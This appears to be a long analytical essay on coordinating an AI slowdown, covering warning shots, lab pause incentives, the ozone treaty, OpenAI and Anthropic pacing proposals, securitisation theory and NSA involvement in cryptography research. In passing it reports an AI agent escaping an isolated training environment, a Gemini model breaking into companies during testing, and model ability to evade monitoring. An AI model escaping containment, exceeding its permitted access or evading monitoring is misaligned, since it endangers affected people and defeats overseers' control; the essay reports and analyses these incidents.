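The best-known argument for pessimism is *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022). Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to stop the race towards superintelligence, compared AI with gain-of-function research after COVID-19. The pandemic killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. Gain-of-function research might cause another one, and banning it should be fairly easy because governments fund much of it and few people would lose money. Yet campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing". AI has far more money behind it, and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. Soares argued that if governments could not manage the easier problem after a disaster, a disaster would probably not make them manage the harder one.

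Soares had some sympathy for the reply that sensible advisers might have more influence by the time AI becomes dangerous, but he wanted to know why they would be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

Other commenters on the essay gave examples of competent government. Programmers fixed the Y2K date bug before it could cause widespread failures, and the United States paid to secure nuclear weapons in the former Soviet Union. One commenter who had followed the fight over pandemic funding blamed weak public pressure for the loss of the $30 billion that President Biden had originally proposed. Another said that campaigners usually expect a major reform to take six to ten years.

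The best reply, *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, had appeared a few months earlier, in answer to others who had drawn the same lesson from the pandemic. It argues that Three Mile Island is a closer comparison than COVID-19. The accident caused no confirmed deaths, yet the regulation that followed made new reactors too expensive to build. Most people saw the pandemic as a natural disaster with nobody in particular to punish, whereas an AI disaster would have a company behind it, probably a large and unpopular one, and politicians would compete to condemn it. The response might be as clumsy as the one to the September 11 attacks, but it would be expensive for AI developers.

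Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares's, objected in the comments that a disaster could just as easily speed up AI development by convincing people of AI's power. He thought a disaster would turn failure into success only if the world had already been close to success. Another commenter noted that the rules after Three Mile Island restricted civilian power stations but not nuclear weapons. Something slightly similar happened in June 2026, when approved companies and federal agencies got Mythos 5 back several days before the public got Fable.

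The two sides partly disagree about what counts as success. Regulation could slow AI companies down a great deal, as the reply predicts, and still fail to make AI safe. Soares worries about this outcome, and the reply concedes it is possible.

His example from biology is less convincing now. In July 2026, the US banned federal funding for high-risk pathogen research, which is well short of the global ban he had in mind but more than "approximately nothing". The ban came about six and a half years after the pandemic began, which fits the campaigners' usual timetable. A similar delay would be too long if dangerous AI arrives within two or three years.

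On AI itself, events in 2026 have fit the pessimists' view better. In August 2025 the website for the book Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky described the world's reaction to earlier signs of misbehaviour as "a collective shrug". Its page *Will there be warning shots?* also predicted that developers would respond to a disaster by arguing for more capable AI. "Shrug" no longer fits, because after July there were hearings, state investigations and a lawsuit. But by early December nothing in the official response had stopped OpenAI from building stronger models, and security agencies were recommending AI as a defence.

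The prediction that a company would get the blame has held up well, especially in the states. The larger prediction, that AI research would shrink after a major disaster, remains untested because the July attack was not one. The same website says prepared politicians could use even a minor disaster to win a ban on superintelligence, much as officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the September 2001 attacks. That precedent is uncomfortable for people who want a wise response, because Iraq had little to do with those attacks.

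## Governments, researchers and companies as sources of coordination

By the end of November 2026, the leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted AI developers to slow down together. A developer that slows down alone may lose customers to a rival that builds the same thing a little later. A joint slowdown needs evidence that developers find convincing, a limit they all accept and a way to deal with anyone who ignores it. Researchers, companies and governments can each supply only some of these.

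### What each group can do

| | How fast it can act | Can it punish a developer? | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Weeks, if a company gives them access | No | Anyone who trusts their evidence |
| Companies | Days | No, except by ending their own cooperation | Their own models |
| Governments | Days with an existing power, often years with a new law | Yes | Their own territory and market, and other countries through treaties |

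Competitors may accept evidence from outside researchers that they would not accept from each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one way to produce such evidence. To learn whether a model could help with a biological attack, testers ask novices to simulate the main steps with and without the model, and measure how much the model raises their success rate.

Tests like this allow "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises a precaution if its models reach a certain ability. Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker, points out that people with very different expectations about AI progress can support such promises. At the 2024 Seoul summit, 16 companies signed safety commitments, and governments set up a network of AI safety institutes to share information about testing. But if-then promises are only as reliable as the tests, and researchers cannot make a company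 keep its promise. Even the biologists' restraint around the Asilomar meeting was weakening by the time the NIH made it a condition of grants.

Companies can change course faster than anyone else. In September, after an agent escaped from an isolated training environment, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models. The company says it did so "at a real competitive cost", Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that calls for four layers of checks, including outside evaluations and supervision by independent boards. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.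 Peer pressure worked better in the US nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), where a regulator could close a plant that ignored its peers.

Companies that agree to slow down AI development may also break the law. US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a safety motive is a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that competing on price would lead to work that endangered the public. Sharing safety research is usually lawful, but a joint promise to delay a model is much riskier.

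AI companies have called for an antitrust exemption, which Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismiss as "a ruse". Their suspicion has some basis. As Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive called for a slowdown, and a slowdown could help the leader stay ahead. The Defense Production Act already allows something narrower than a general exemption. The government can approve a particular agreement between competitors and give them a defence against antitrust claims, as it did for medical suppliers during COVID-19.

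A government can also order every developer to do the same thing, and companies that obey a law are not colluding. But new laws take a long time to pass. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. Governments can act faster when they use existing powers, as when the Commerce Department's letter took his company's models offline within hours.

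### Two laboratories and a fine

An example with two labs, which must each decide whether to pause or race, shows why a penalty matters. The numbers are invented and represent everything a lab cares about, including money and safety.

| A lab's own payoff | If the other lab pauses | If the other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 3 | 0 |
| It races | 5 | 1 |

If the other lab pauses, a lab earns 5 by racing and 3 by pausing. If the other lab races, it earns 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and earn 1, although both would have earned 3 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

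Now suppose a government fines any lab that races an amount F. If the other lab pauses, racing earns 5 − F, which is less than the 3 earned by pausing only if F is above 2. If the other lab races, racing earns 1 − F, which is less than the 0 earned by pausing if F is above 1. A fine above 2 therefore makes pausing the better choice whatever the other lab does.

A fine of 1.5 could backfire by giving the lead to whichever lab cared least about the fine. A lab racing alone would still earn 3.5, more than the 3 it would get if both paused, but a lab whose rival was already racing would choose to pause and get 0 rather than race and lose 0.5. One lab would therefore race while the other paused.

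Governments can also make racing more attractive. The prospect of a large defence contract for the winner might raise the lone racer's gain from 5 to 8. Pausing then beats racing only if 3 is more than 8 − F, so the fine, F, must exceed 5. If the regulator catches only half of the labs that race, the fine must exceed 10. A government that wants a pause may find it easier to withdraw the contract than to collect a fine that large.

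Evidence can partly replace a fine. If researchers convince both labs that racing alone is dangerous for the racer, and so has a payoff of only 2, each lab will want to pause as long as it expects the other to pause. The labs then need reassurance about each other more than punishment, and inspections or shared data might be enough. Convincing only one lab doesn't help, because the other will still race. Evidence also doesn't help if a disaster would hurt both labs equally whoever caused it, as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes.

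### Two states that nobody can fine

If the two racers are the United States and China instead of two labs, no authority stands above them to impose the fine. Each state can still threaten to race in future if the other races now. If they face the same choice repeatedly, and p is the chance that each round leads to another, two states that always pause can each expect a total of 3/(1 − p). A state that breaks the pause gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + p/(1 − p). Pausing is at least as good if p is at least one half. If racing alone yields 8 instead of 5, p must be at least 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

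The threat is useless if one round could decide the race permanently, as some people expect of AI that improves itself. It also works only if each state can see what the other is doing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests in late 1958 without a treaty, and none resumed until the Soviet Union did so openly in 1961. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing it. A training run is easier to hide than a nuclear explosion but harder to hide than a small laboratory, because it needs a huge data centre.

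### How governments, scientists and DuPont protected the ozone layer

States can threaten to stop trading with one another even when they cannot impose fines. Governments used this threat in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a hypothesis that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Chemical companies lobbied against wider limits for about a decade, and DuPont, the largest producer, argued that the evidence was too weak.

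In March 1985 governments agreed on a convention that committed them to research and cooperation but did not limit CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically each spring. The ozone "hole" made the danger easy to picture, but scientists had not yet confirmed that CFCs caused it when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987.

DuPont changed its position in 1986 and supported international limits on CFCs. American producers had already lost the spray can market at home and feared that Congress would restrict them further while their European competitors carried on. A treaty would bind those competitors too. DuPont was also well placed to sell substitutes, but these cost more, so few customers would have bought them without limits on CFCs. Historians disagree about how much these commercial motives mattered compared with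 the science. Either way, government action changed what the company stood to gain.

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to halve their CFC use by about the end of the century. Members also agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which made producing them less profitable for non-members. Governments could tighten the limits as evidence improved. DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and in 1990 governments agreed on a full phase-out and a fund to help poorer countries. Countries have since phased out about 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, compared with 1990 levels.

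AI developers have less reason than DuPont had to welcome a limit. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, whereas frontier models are the AI companies' main product, and nobody has a safer substitute to sell. CFCs also gave no country a military advantage. Officials could count CFCs in tonnes, but AI companies still disagree about what to measure.

### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's reply

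Amodei had called in September for developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They also called it "imperative to continue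 building smarter AI" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in four every time, its perplexity is 4, and better predictors have lower scores. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the scores of 13 of the company's models the week before. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the logarithm of perplexity, which researchers call loss, had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Outsiders could not have found this without OpenAI's data, but publishing the data also gave OpenAI's competitors useful information.

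Constantin noted that OpenAI's post did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, *People must remain in control of the future*, called the post a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair complaint about the text, but a limit that moves with safety work could still delay a company for months if someone outside the company decided when to move it.

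The proposal also departs from *Governance of superintelligence*, which Altman and Brockman wrote in 2023 with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. They argued that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. Pacing development requires less than stopping it, but somebody would still have to monitor every developer.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

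- **Loss misses later training.** Companies first train a model to predict text and then use reinforcement learning. Loss measures only the first stage. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, but scored 137 on a broad measure of ability against 149 for o3, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
- **Companies can game it.** A developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable, at almost no cost.
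- **It could push work in a riskier direction.** If a limit covers only text prediction, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Lorica (2026) pointed out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that a pause might also give companies time to find better training methods, so that they would move faster once it ended. A more basic problem, which Zvi Mowshowitz raised in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), is that companies' scores are not directly comparable because each company divides text into different units and tests on different data.

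Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This differs only partly from Pachocki's proposal, which based limits on loss "and other measurements". Kaplan's measures relate more directly to the danger that worries both companies, but they are harder to define and leave more room for argument about whether a model has exceeded a limit.

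Sharing these figures could help each company see what the other is doing, but it does not reduce what a company gains by racing alone. It therefore provides the reassurance in the two-lab example but not the fine. Amodei (2026) seems to accept that voluntary steps need legal backing. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* sets out principles for AI legislation, along with steps Anthropic had already taken towards them.

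### Whether China would pause

An American law could make OpenAI and Anthropic slow down, but not Chinese developers. Senators argued about this at the hearing on rogue AI on 30 September. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down could put the United States at a disadvantage if China imposed no similar limits. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked why China's government, which severely restricts the internet and social media, would let rogue agents run loose in its economy. In Liu's account, none of the three cited any Chinese government statement about a pause.

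China's registration rules for AI services and its emergency planning give Gallego's argument some support, because they suggest that Beijing would act against an agent that threatened domestic order. They are much weaker evidence that it would hold back research, since the registration rules mostly don't cover research and a government can want both tight control of AI and the most capable models.

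The history of nuclear testing partly supports both sides. The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992. China continued testing until July 1996, so Ernst would have been right for almost four years. China then announced a moratorium and signed the treaty banning tests in September 1996, after it had finished its own tests and when other nuclear powers were ready to sign too. US officials have since accused China of secret small tests, which it denies.

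In *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission*, Cilluffo and Sellers (2026) argue that American security cannot depend on warnings, transparency or restraint from a Chinese developer. They still want American developers to slow down or pause when they cannot control a risk. These positions are compatible if the pauses do not use up the American lead. An American slowdown might also slow Chinese companies somewhat, to the extent that they learn from American models' answers.

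How much the United States would lose by pausing also depends on the consequences of a Chinese lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which abilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination. If the answer is a few months' lead in models that both countries can soon build, the payoff for racing while the other country pauses is closer to 5 than to 8.

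There is too little evidence to predict what China would do. The existing evidence supports Ernst's view of an unconditional pause by the United States alone, but it does not show that China would refuse a mutual limit that both sides could verify. Nobody has offered China such a limit, and Britain's planned Manchester Compact could be an opportunity to find out whether it would accept one.

### When governments help and when they get in the way

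Governments help most when they make it safe for companies to keep their promises. A rule that applies to every large developer protects careful ones from being undercut by competitors, as the treaty on CFCs did for DuPont. Governments can also require companies to share information they would rather keep private. In September, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during testing, after similar disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The companies had discovered their failures separately, although a warning from one might have led the others to check sooner.

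Cilluffo and Sellers propose that developers share warnings with one another and with organisations that might be affected, and report serious incidents to the authorities. They would also place independent evaluators inside the companies, with access comparable to employees' and freedom to publish their safety findings. Officials could suspend work if developers could not show that it was safe. Researchers would then have the access they now have to negotiate, and companies would face a penalty for breaking their promises.

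A government can also displace the other groups by acting in secret or dealing with one company at a time. The administration's tests for frontier models are classified and its August framework is unpublished, so outside researchers cannot check the threshold or improve it. A developer that expects a private letter from the government has more reason to stay on good terms with officials than to agree on a standard with its rivals. Even so, the June order against Anthropic prompted Amazon, Microsoft and Google to help the company draft a common scale for jailbreaks. Government pressure seems to have helped mainly because the companies were free to work out a public standard themselves.

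A voluntary agreement can also displace a law. Basu said the White House accord formalised self-regulation as Washington's response to the year's safety failures. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The text mentions possible future "laws or regulations". If Congress uses the accord as a first draft of those laws, the companies' work on audits could save lawmakers time. If the White House uses it as a reason not to legislate, companies that comply will bear costs that others can avoid by breaking the accord without penalty.

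## Securitisation and its risks for AI research

Governments can regulate AI companies through ordinary laws, but in 2026 the United States relied more on its national security powers. International relations scholars use securitisation theory to explain how an issue moves from ordinary politics to the security agencies. One of them concluded from past cases that great powers usually fail to control a danger to everyone once they treat it as a contest between nations.

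### The parts of a securitising claim

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitisation theory in their 1998 book *Security*. In their account, an issue becomes a security issue when someone with authority declares that it threatens the survival of something valuable, and an audience accepts this. The government can then take measures that the audience would normally reject, such as detention without trial. In 2009 Buzan and Wæver extended the theory to macrosecuritisation, in which the thing to be protected is larger than a state.

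| Part | Meaning | National version for AI | Version for all humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securitising actor | Whoever declares the threat | A security commission | A group of scientists |
| Threat | What endangers survival | China building superintelligence first | AI that nobody can control |
| Referent object | What must survive | The United States | Humanity |
| Audience | Whoever must accept the claim | Congress and the president | Governments of the great powers |
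| Extraordinary measures | Steps outside normal politics | A secret crash programme | A worldwide halt |

An issue can be securitised and still be a real threat. Gideon Futerman, a researcher who has applied the theory to AI, compares pollution with a missile strike. If a country builds a coal power station near a border and the pollution kills ten of its neighbour's citizens a year, nobody expects the neighbour to bomb the power station. If the country fires a missile that kills five people, bombing the launch site becomes a realistic option. The smaller harm can lead to the stronger response because people already think of missiles as a security matter.

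The theory fits less well when officials act in private. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic was a private letter, and no public audience had accepted the case for it beforehand. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that securitisation can also happen through practice, when officials simply treat an issue as a threat. Much of what the US government did about AI in 2026 fits that description.

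### Sears's ten cases

In his 2023 doctoral thesis, Nathan Sears asked why states so often fail to act on threats to all of humanity. The thesis covers ten cases: the international control of atomic energy, nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, the ozone hole, nuclear winter, global warming, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, AI, the climate emergency and biodiversity loss. Governments had at least partial success in addressing proliferation, biological weapons, the ozone hole and nuclear winter.

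Sears argues that the outcome depends on the great powers because no world authority can act on humanity's behalf. Great powers can agree when their leaders see a shared danger, but leaders who see a contest between nations put national power first. Sears names three influences on which view prevails: how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups influence the government, and what leaders believe about the threat. According to the abstract reproduced in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, efforts to protect humanity fail when "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

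### The failure to control atomic energy in 1946

The earliest of the three cases Sears examined in detail is the attempt to put atomic energy under international control. In January 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the United Nations set up a commission on the subject. That March, a group advising the State Department, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed that an international authority take over the world's uranium mines and its most dangerous nuclear plants. Their plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, relied more on openness than on punishment and depended on cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. The group proposed that the authority also do advanced research, because a body that only enforced rules might not recognise new dangers.

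President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," Baruch told the commission on 14 June, as quoted in the Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005). The speech, reproduced in *The Baruch Plan*, kept the idea of an authority that would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic activities. Baruch added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

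Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. Each proposal required the other side to take the first risk. In July, while the talks continued, the United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific. The commission approved Baruch's plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

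The American and Soviet governments had talked about humanity's survival but ended up protecting themselves from each other. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reviews the years from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about other powerful technologies, and finds that even radical schemes for international control can win support. But in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. He might have rejected any plan that left the Americans with bombs in the meantime, however they described it.

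### How much ten cases can show

Ten cases is a small sample, and they cover only about six separate subjects, because four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate. The AI case is also out of date. According to Lecavalier (2023), Sears defended the thesis in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so it covers neither the AI summits nor the incidents of 2026.

Another objection is to the definition of failure. Sears says macrosecuritisation fails when someone with a reasonable claim to authority presents an issue as a threat to humanity's existence and states do not respond strongly enough to reduce the danger. By this definition, failure always leaves humanity in danger. Futerman relied on it in 2024, and when a reader objected, he agreed that he had worded the point poorly and that the definition was slippery.

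The claim that national rivalry causes failure is hard to test, though it is not true by definition. Rivalry can make leaders both talk about national security and refuse a treaty, in which case the talk does not cause the refusal. A fair test would classify what leaders said before each decision, without looking at the outcome, and compare cases with similar levels of rivalry. The ozone case is a poor comparison with atomic energy because refrigerants gave no country a military advantage.

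Biological weapons are harder for Sears to explain. The United States gave up its programme in 1969 largely for its own security, since it already had nuclear weapons and did not want a cheaper means of mass killing to spread. As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out, a decision based on national interest helped lead to a treaty that protected everyone. The Soviet Union then secretly broke the treaty, so the success was only partial. Together, the cases are good evidence that rivals rarely give up a weapon they think they need, but much weaker evidence that describing the danger differently would have changed the result.

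### What 25 American texts say about AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied the language of 25 texts from the US government, technical organisations and experts, and CNN and *The New York Times*. They used the software Atlas.ti to label passages with 30 codes, such as "risk" or "adversary". They took the first codes from the theory and added others after an initial reading. They then counted how often each code appeared and how often pairs of codes appeared together.

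They distinguish three ways of discussing a danger. Threat-based language describes direct harm, usually from a named adversary, and justifies exceptional measures such as secrecy. Risk-based language describes conditions that could lead to harm and supports precautions such as safety margins. In normal politics, people weigh the issue against other things they value. Only two of the 25 texts took this last approach.

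"Security" was the most common code, with 1,367 uses. "Militarisation" had 575 and "adversary" 255. The pairs of codes are more informative:

| Code | Times with "risk" | Times with "threat" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 66 | 7 | 9.4 |
| Control | 106 | 14 | 7.6 |
| Militarisation | 27 | 11 | 2.5 |
| Security | 145 | 90 | 1.6 |

"Risk" (1,135 uses) was about three times as common as "threat" (383). "Regulation" was more than nine times as likely to appear with "risk" as with "threat", while "security" was more likely to appear with "threat".

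Government bodies also differed from one another. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up 20.3 per cent of the codes and "militarisation" 1.6 per cent. In the 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "regulation" made up 3.3 per cent and "militarisation" 10.7 per cent. The report mentioned China 696 times. The technical organisations mostly wrote about dangers to all of humanity.

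This is partly unsurprising, because a commission on national security will write about national security whatever its members think of regulation. The two documents are also four years apart. The study describes the language institutions use but does not measure whether it led to different policies. All the texts predate President Trump's second term.

The two researchers conclude that risk-based language is more compatible with international cooperation, though it can make people feel permanently unsafe. They also think national security measures don't always harm other countries. For example, if the United States made AI companies guard their models' weights against Chinese spies, terrorists would find those weights harder to steal too. They think the result depends less on whom a government wants to protect than on what it sees as the threat and how it responds. A government that mainly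 fears AI-made pathogens or a loss of control over AI may make everyone safer, while one that mainly fears losing an AI race probably won't.

### What the safety institutes' new names changed

Two government AI institutes were renamed in 2025, which gives a rough check on how much the words matter. In February the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (it has since been renamed again). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

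The British institute put "security" in its name but continued to study loss of control, and it still publishes detailed test results, including those of 1 December 2026 on OpenAI's models. The American centre chose a name about innovation, published comparisons of Chinese and American models, and later stopped publishing its research. An institute's new name is evidently a poor guide to how open it will be, and its budget and the office it answers to probably matter more.

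### Aschenbrenner's case and Futerman's reply

The best-known argument for treating advanced AI as a national security matter is *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He had worked at OpenAI and then founded an AI investment firm. Aschenbrenner expected AI to be able to do the work of AI researchers by about 2027. He argued that millions of copies could then make years of progress in months and produce superintelligence, which would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons.

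In his view, AI companies' security was too weak to protect such a technology. He worried most that China could steal a model's weights just as the model became able to automate AI research. He also thought it unacceptable for a company's chief executive to hold that much power, and preferred a government with a chain of command and courts. He therefore expected the US government to run or closely direct the work by 2027 or 2028.

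Aschenbrenner also argued for racing on safety grounds. He thought a lead of one or two years would let the United States spend perhaps six extra months making superintelligence safe, while a lead of one or two months would leave no time for this. He summed up his position in three principles: the US government should treat superintelligence as a security issue, the country has to stay ahead, and "we must not screw it up".

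Futerman replied within weeks that the essay was helping to create the race it claimed to describe. By his count, it mentioned national security 31 times and humanity six times. Drawing on Sears, he argued that national rivalry had repeatedly made dangers to humanity worse. He made four main objections:

- Once a government thinks its survival depends on winning, it will not spend its lead on safety. The United States continued the Manhattan Project, its programme to build the atomic bomb, after learning that Germany had no serious bomb project. During the Cold War it feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist.
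- If superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, a rival might attack before the other side finished building it.
- Aschenbrenner dismissed a pause in a few words, then used the impossibility of a pause to justify racing.
- Agreement may be easier than in 1946, because no country has superintelligence yet and so nobody would have to give it up.

Aschenbrenner's defenders reasonably replied that if neither a pause nor a treaty is likely, refusing to work with security officials may only leave decisions to people who know less about the danger. Many Republicans also trust those officials more than they trust AI safety researchers. Futerman answered that other options existed, including ordinary regulation, and that companies could protect their model weights without a government project. He and Aschenbrenner also disagree about how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. Aschenbrenner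 thought a few extra months might be enough, and without that assumption a lead is worth much less.

Events since then have created problems for both Aschenbrenner's and Futerman's positions. By December 2026, some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reported. By Aschenbrenner's reasoning, that lead is too short to leave much time for safety. Futerman had suggested that AI might become so expensive that only a government project could build superintelligence, in which case not starting the project would amount to a pause. But private companies have paid for frontier models themselves, so the absence of a government project has not slowed them.

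### Who speaks for humanity

Treating AI as a threat to all of humanity could also concentrate power. Hobson and Corry's *Existential security* (2023) responds to an article by Sears that proposed humanity's survival as the goal of security policy. They object that "humanity" cannot speak for itself, so whoever is already powerful will decide what it needs. Security in humanity's name could become the work of "a global security elite" within the existing international hierarchy. They also warn that if security policy targets risks instead of threats, emergency powers might never lapse, because a threat can end but some risk of a future catastrophe always remains. Their most extreme example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper on dangerous technologies, which considers surveillance of everyone on Earth.

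Baruch spoke for the whole world, but his plan would have left the United States as the only country with atomic bombs until international controls were working. Limits on superintelligence could look similar to the Indian and Chinese governments if American companies designed them and the US government enforced them.

Hobson and Corry's essay is short and does not examine any case where a measure to protect humanity had this effect. The ozone treaty protected everyone without a global police force, and it created a fund for poorer countries. The essay's argument is a good reason to ask who writes global rules and who can change them, but a weaker reason to avoid such rules when a danger really is global.

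### What the NSA reportedly asked of cryptographers

The clearest recent example of security officials intervening in AI research concerns cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments, messages and software updates. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that in private talks that began in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre that their models were improving at this mathematics faster than expected. The companies had not broken the main forms of encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

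On 2 December the NSA and several technology companies announced that one or more important cryptographic protocols were weaker than experts had believed. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

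Anonymous sources told Reuters that all three companies had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic had been waiting since October, and Google's work had almost stopped in November. The sources also said the agency was considering further restrictions: security clearances for people doing sensitive work in the field, limits on what commercial users could do with the models, and a first look at any significant findings. Reuters could not determine whether these rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them.

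On 8 December the NSA replied that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). It said it was protecting the companies from foreign spies. DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did not say whether it had asked them to pause or narrow their research. The request is therefore well reported but unconfirmed, and VandeHei thought it unclear whether every company had complied.

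### Secrecy

Researchers catch mistakes by reading one another's work. Safety researchers also need to know how other people's models have failed, so they can look for the same failures in their own. If a model fails a classified test, only people with clearances learn from it.

According to VandeHei, the NSA was already examining unreleased models more thoroughly in 2026 than the public knew, and sometimes slowed their release. The administration had rejected or pulled back several models, which VandeHei compared to "a secret regulatory regime". Outside researchers do not know which models these were or what was wrong with them, so they cannot check whether other models have the same problem.

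However, the NSA published its warning about encryption sooner than the companies had expected and followed it with specific guidelines. It also helped write the public advice on containing AI agents in October. Security specialists routinely keep a flaw secret until users can protect themselves, and the months of silence about weak encryption may fit that practice. Secrecy about why officials held back a model is harder to defend, especially once the problem has been fixed.

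### Exclusion of foreign researchers

American AI companies employ researchers from all over the world, but the US government normally gives security clearances only to citizens. If cryptography research required a clearance, companies would have to seek exemptions or move foreign staff to other work. One of Reuters' sources said some cryptographers could lose the right to read their own research if it were classified. The June order had already barred Anthropic's foreign employees from its two strongest models.

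That ban on employees lasted only two weeks, and the clearance rule is still a proposal. Past exclusions lasted longer and sometimes backfired. A 1946 law stopped the United States from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb, so Britain built its own. In 1950 the US government revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist in California. It let him leave for China five years later, and he went on to lead China's missile programme.

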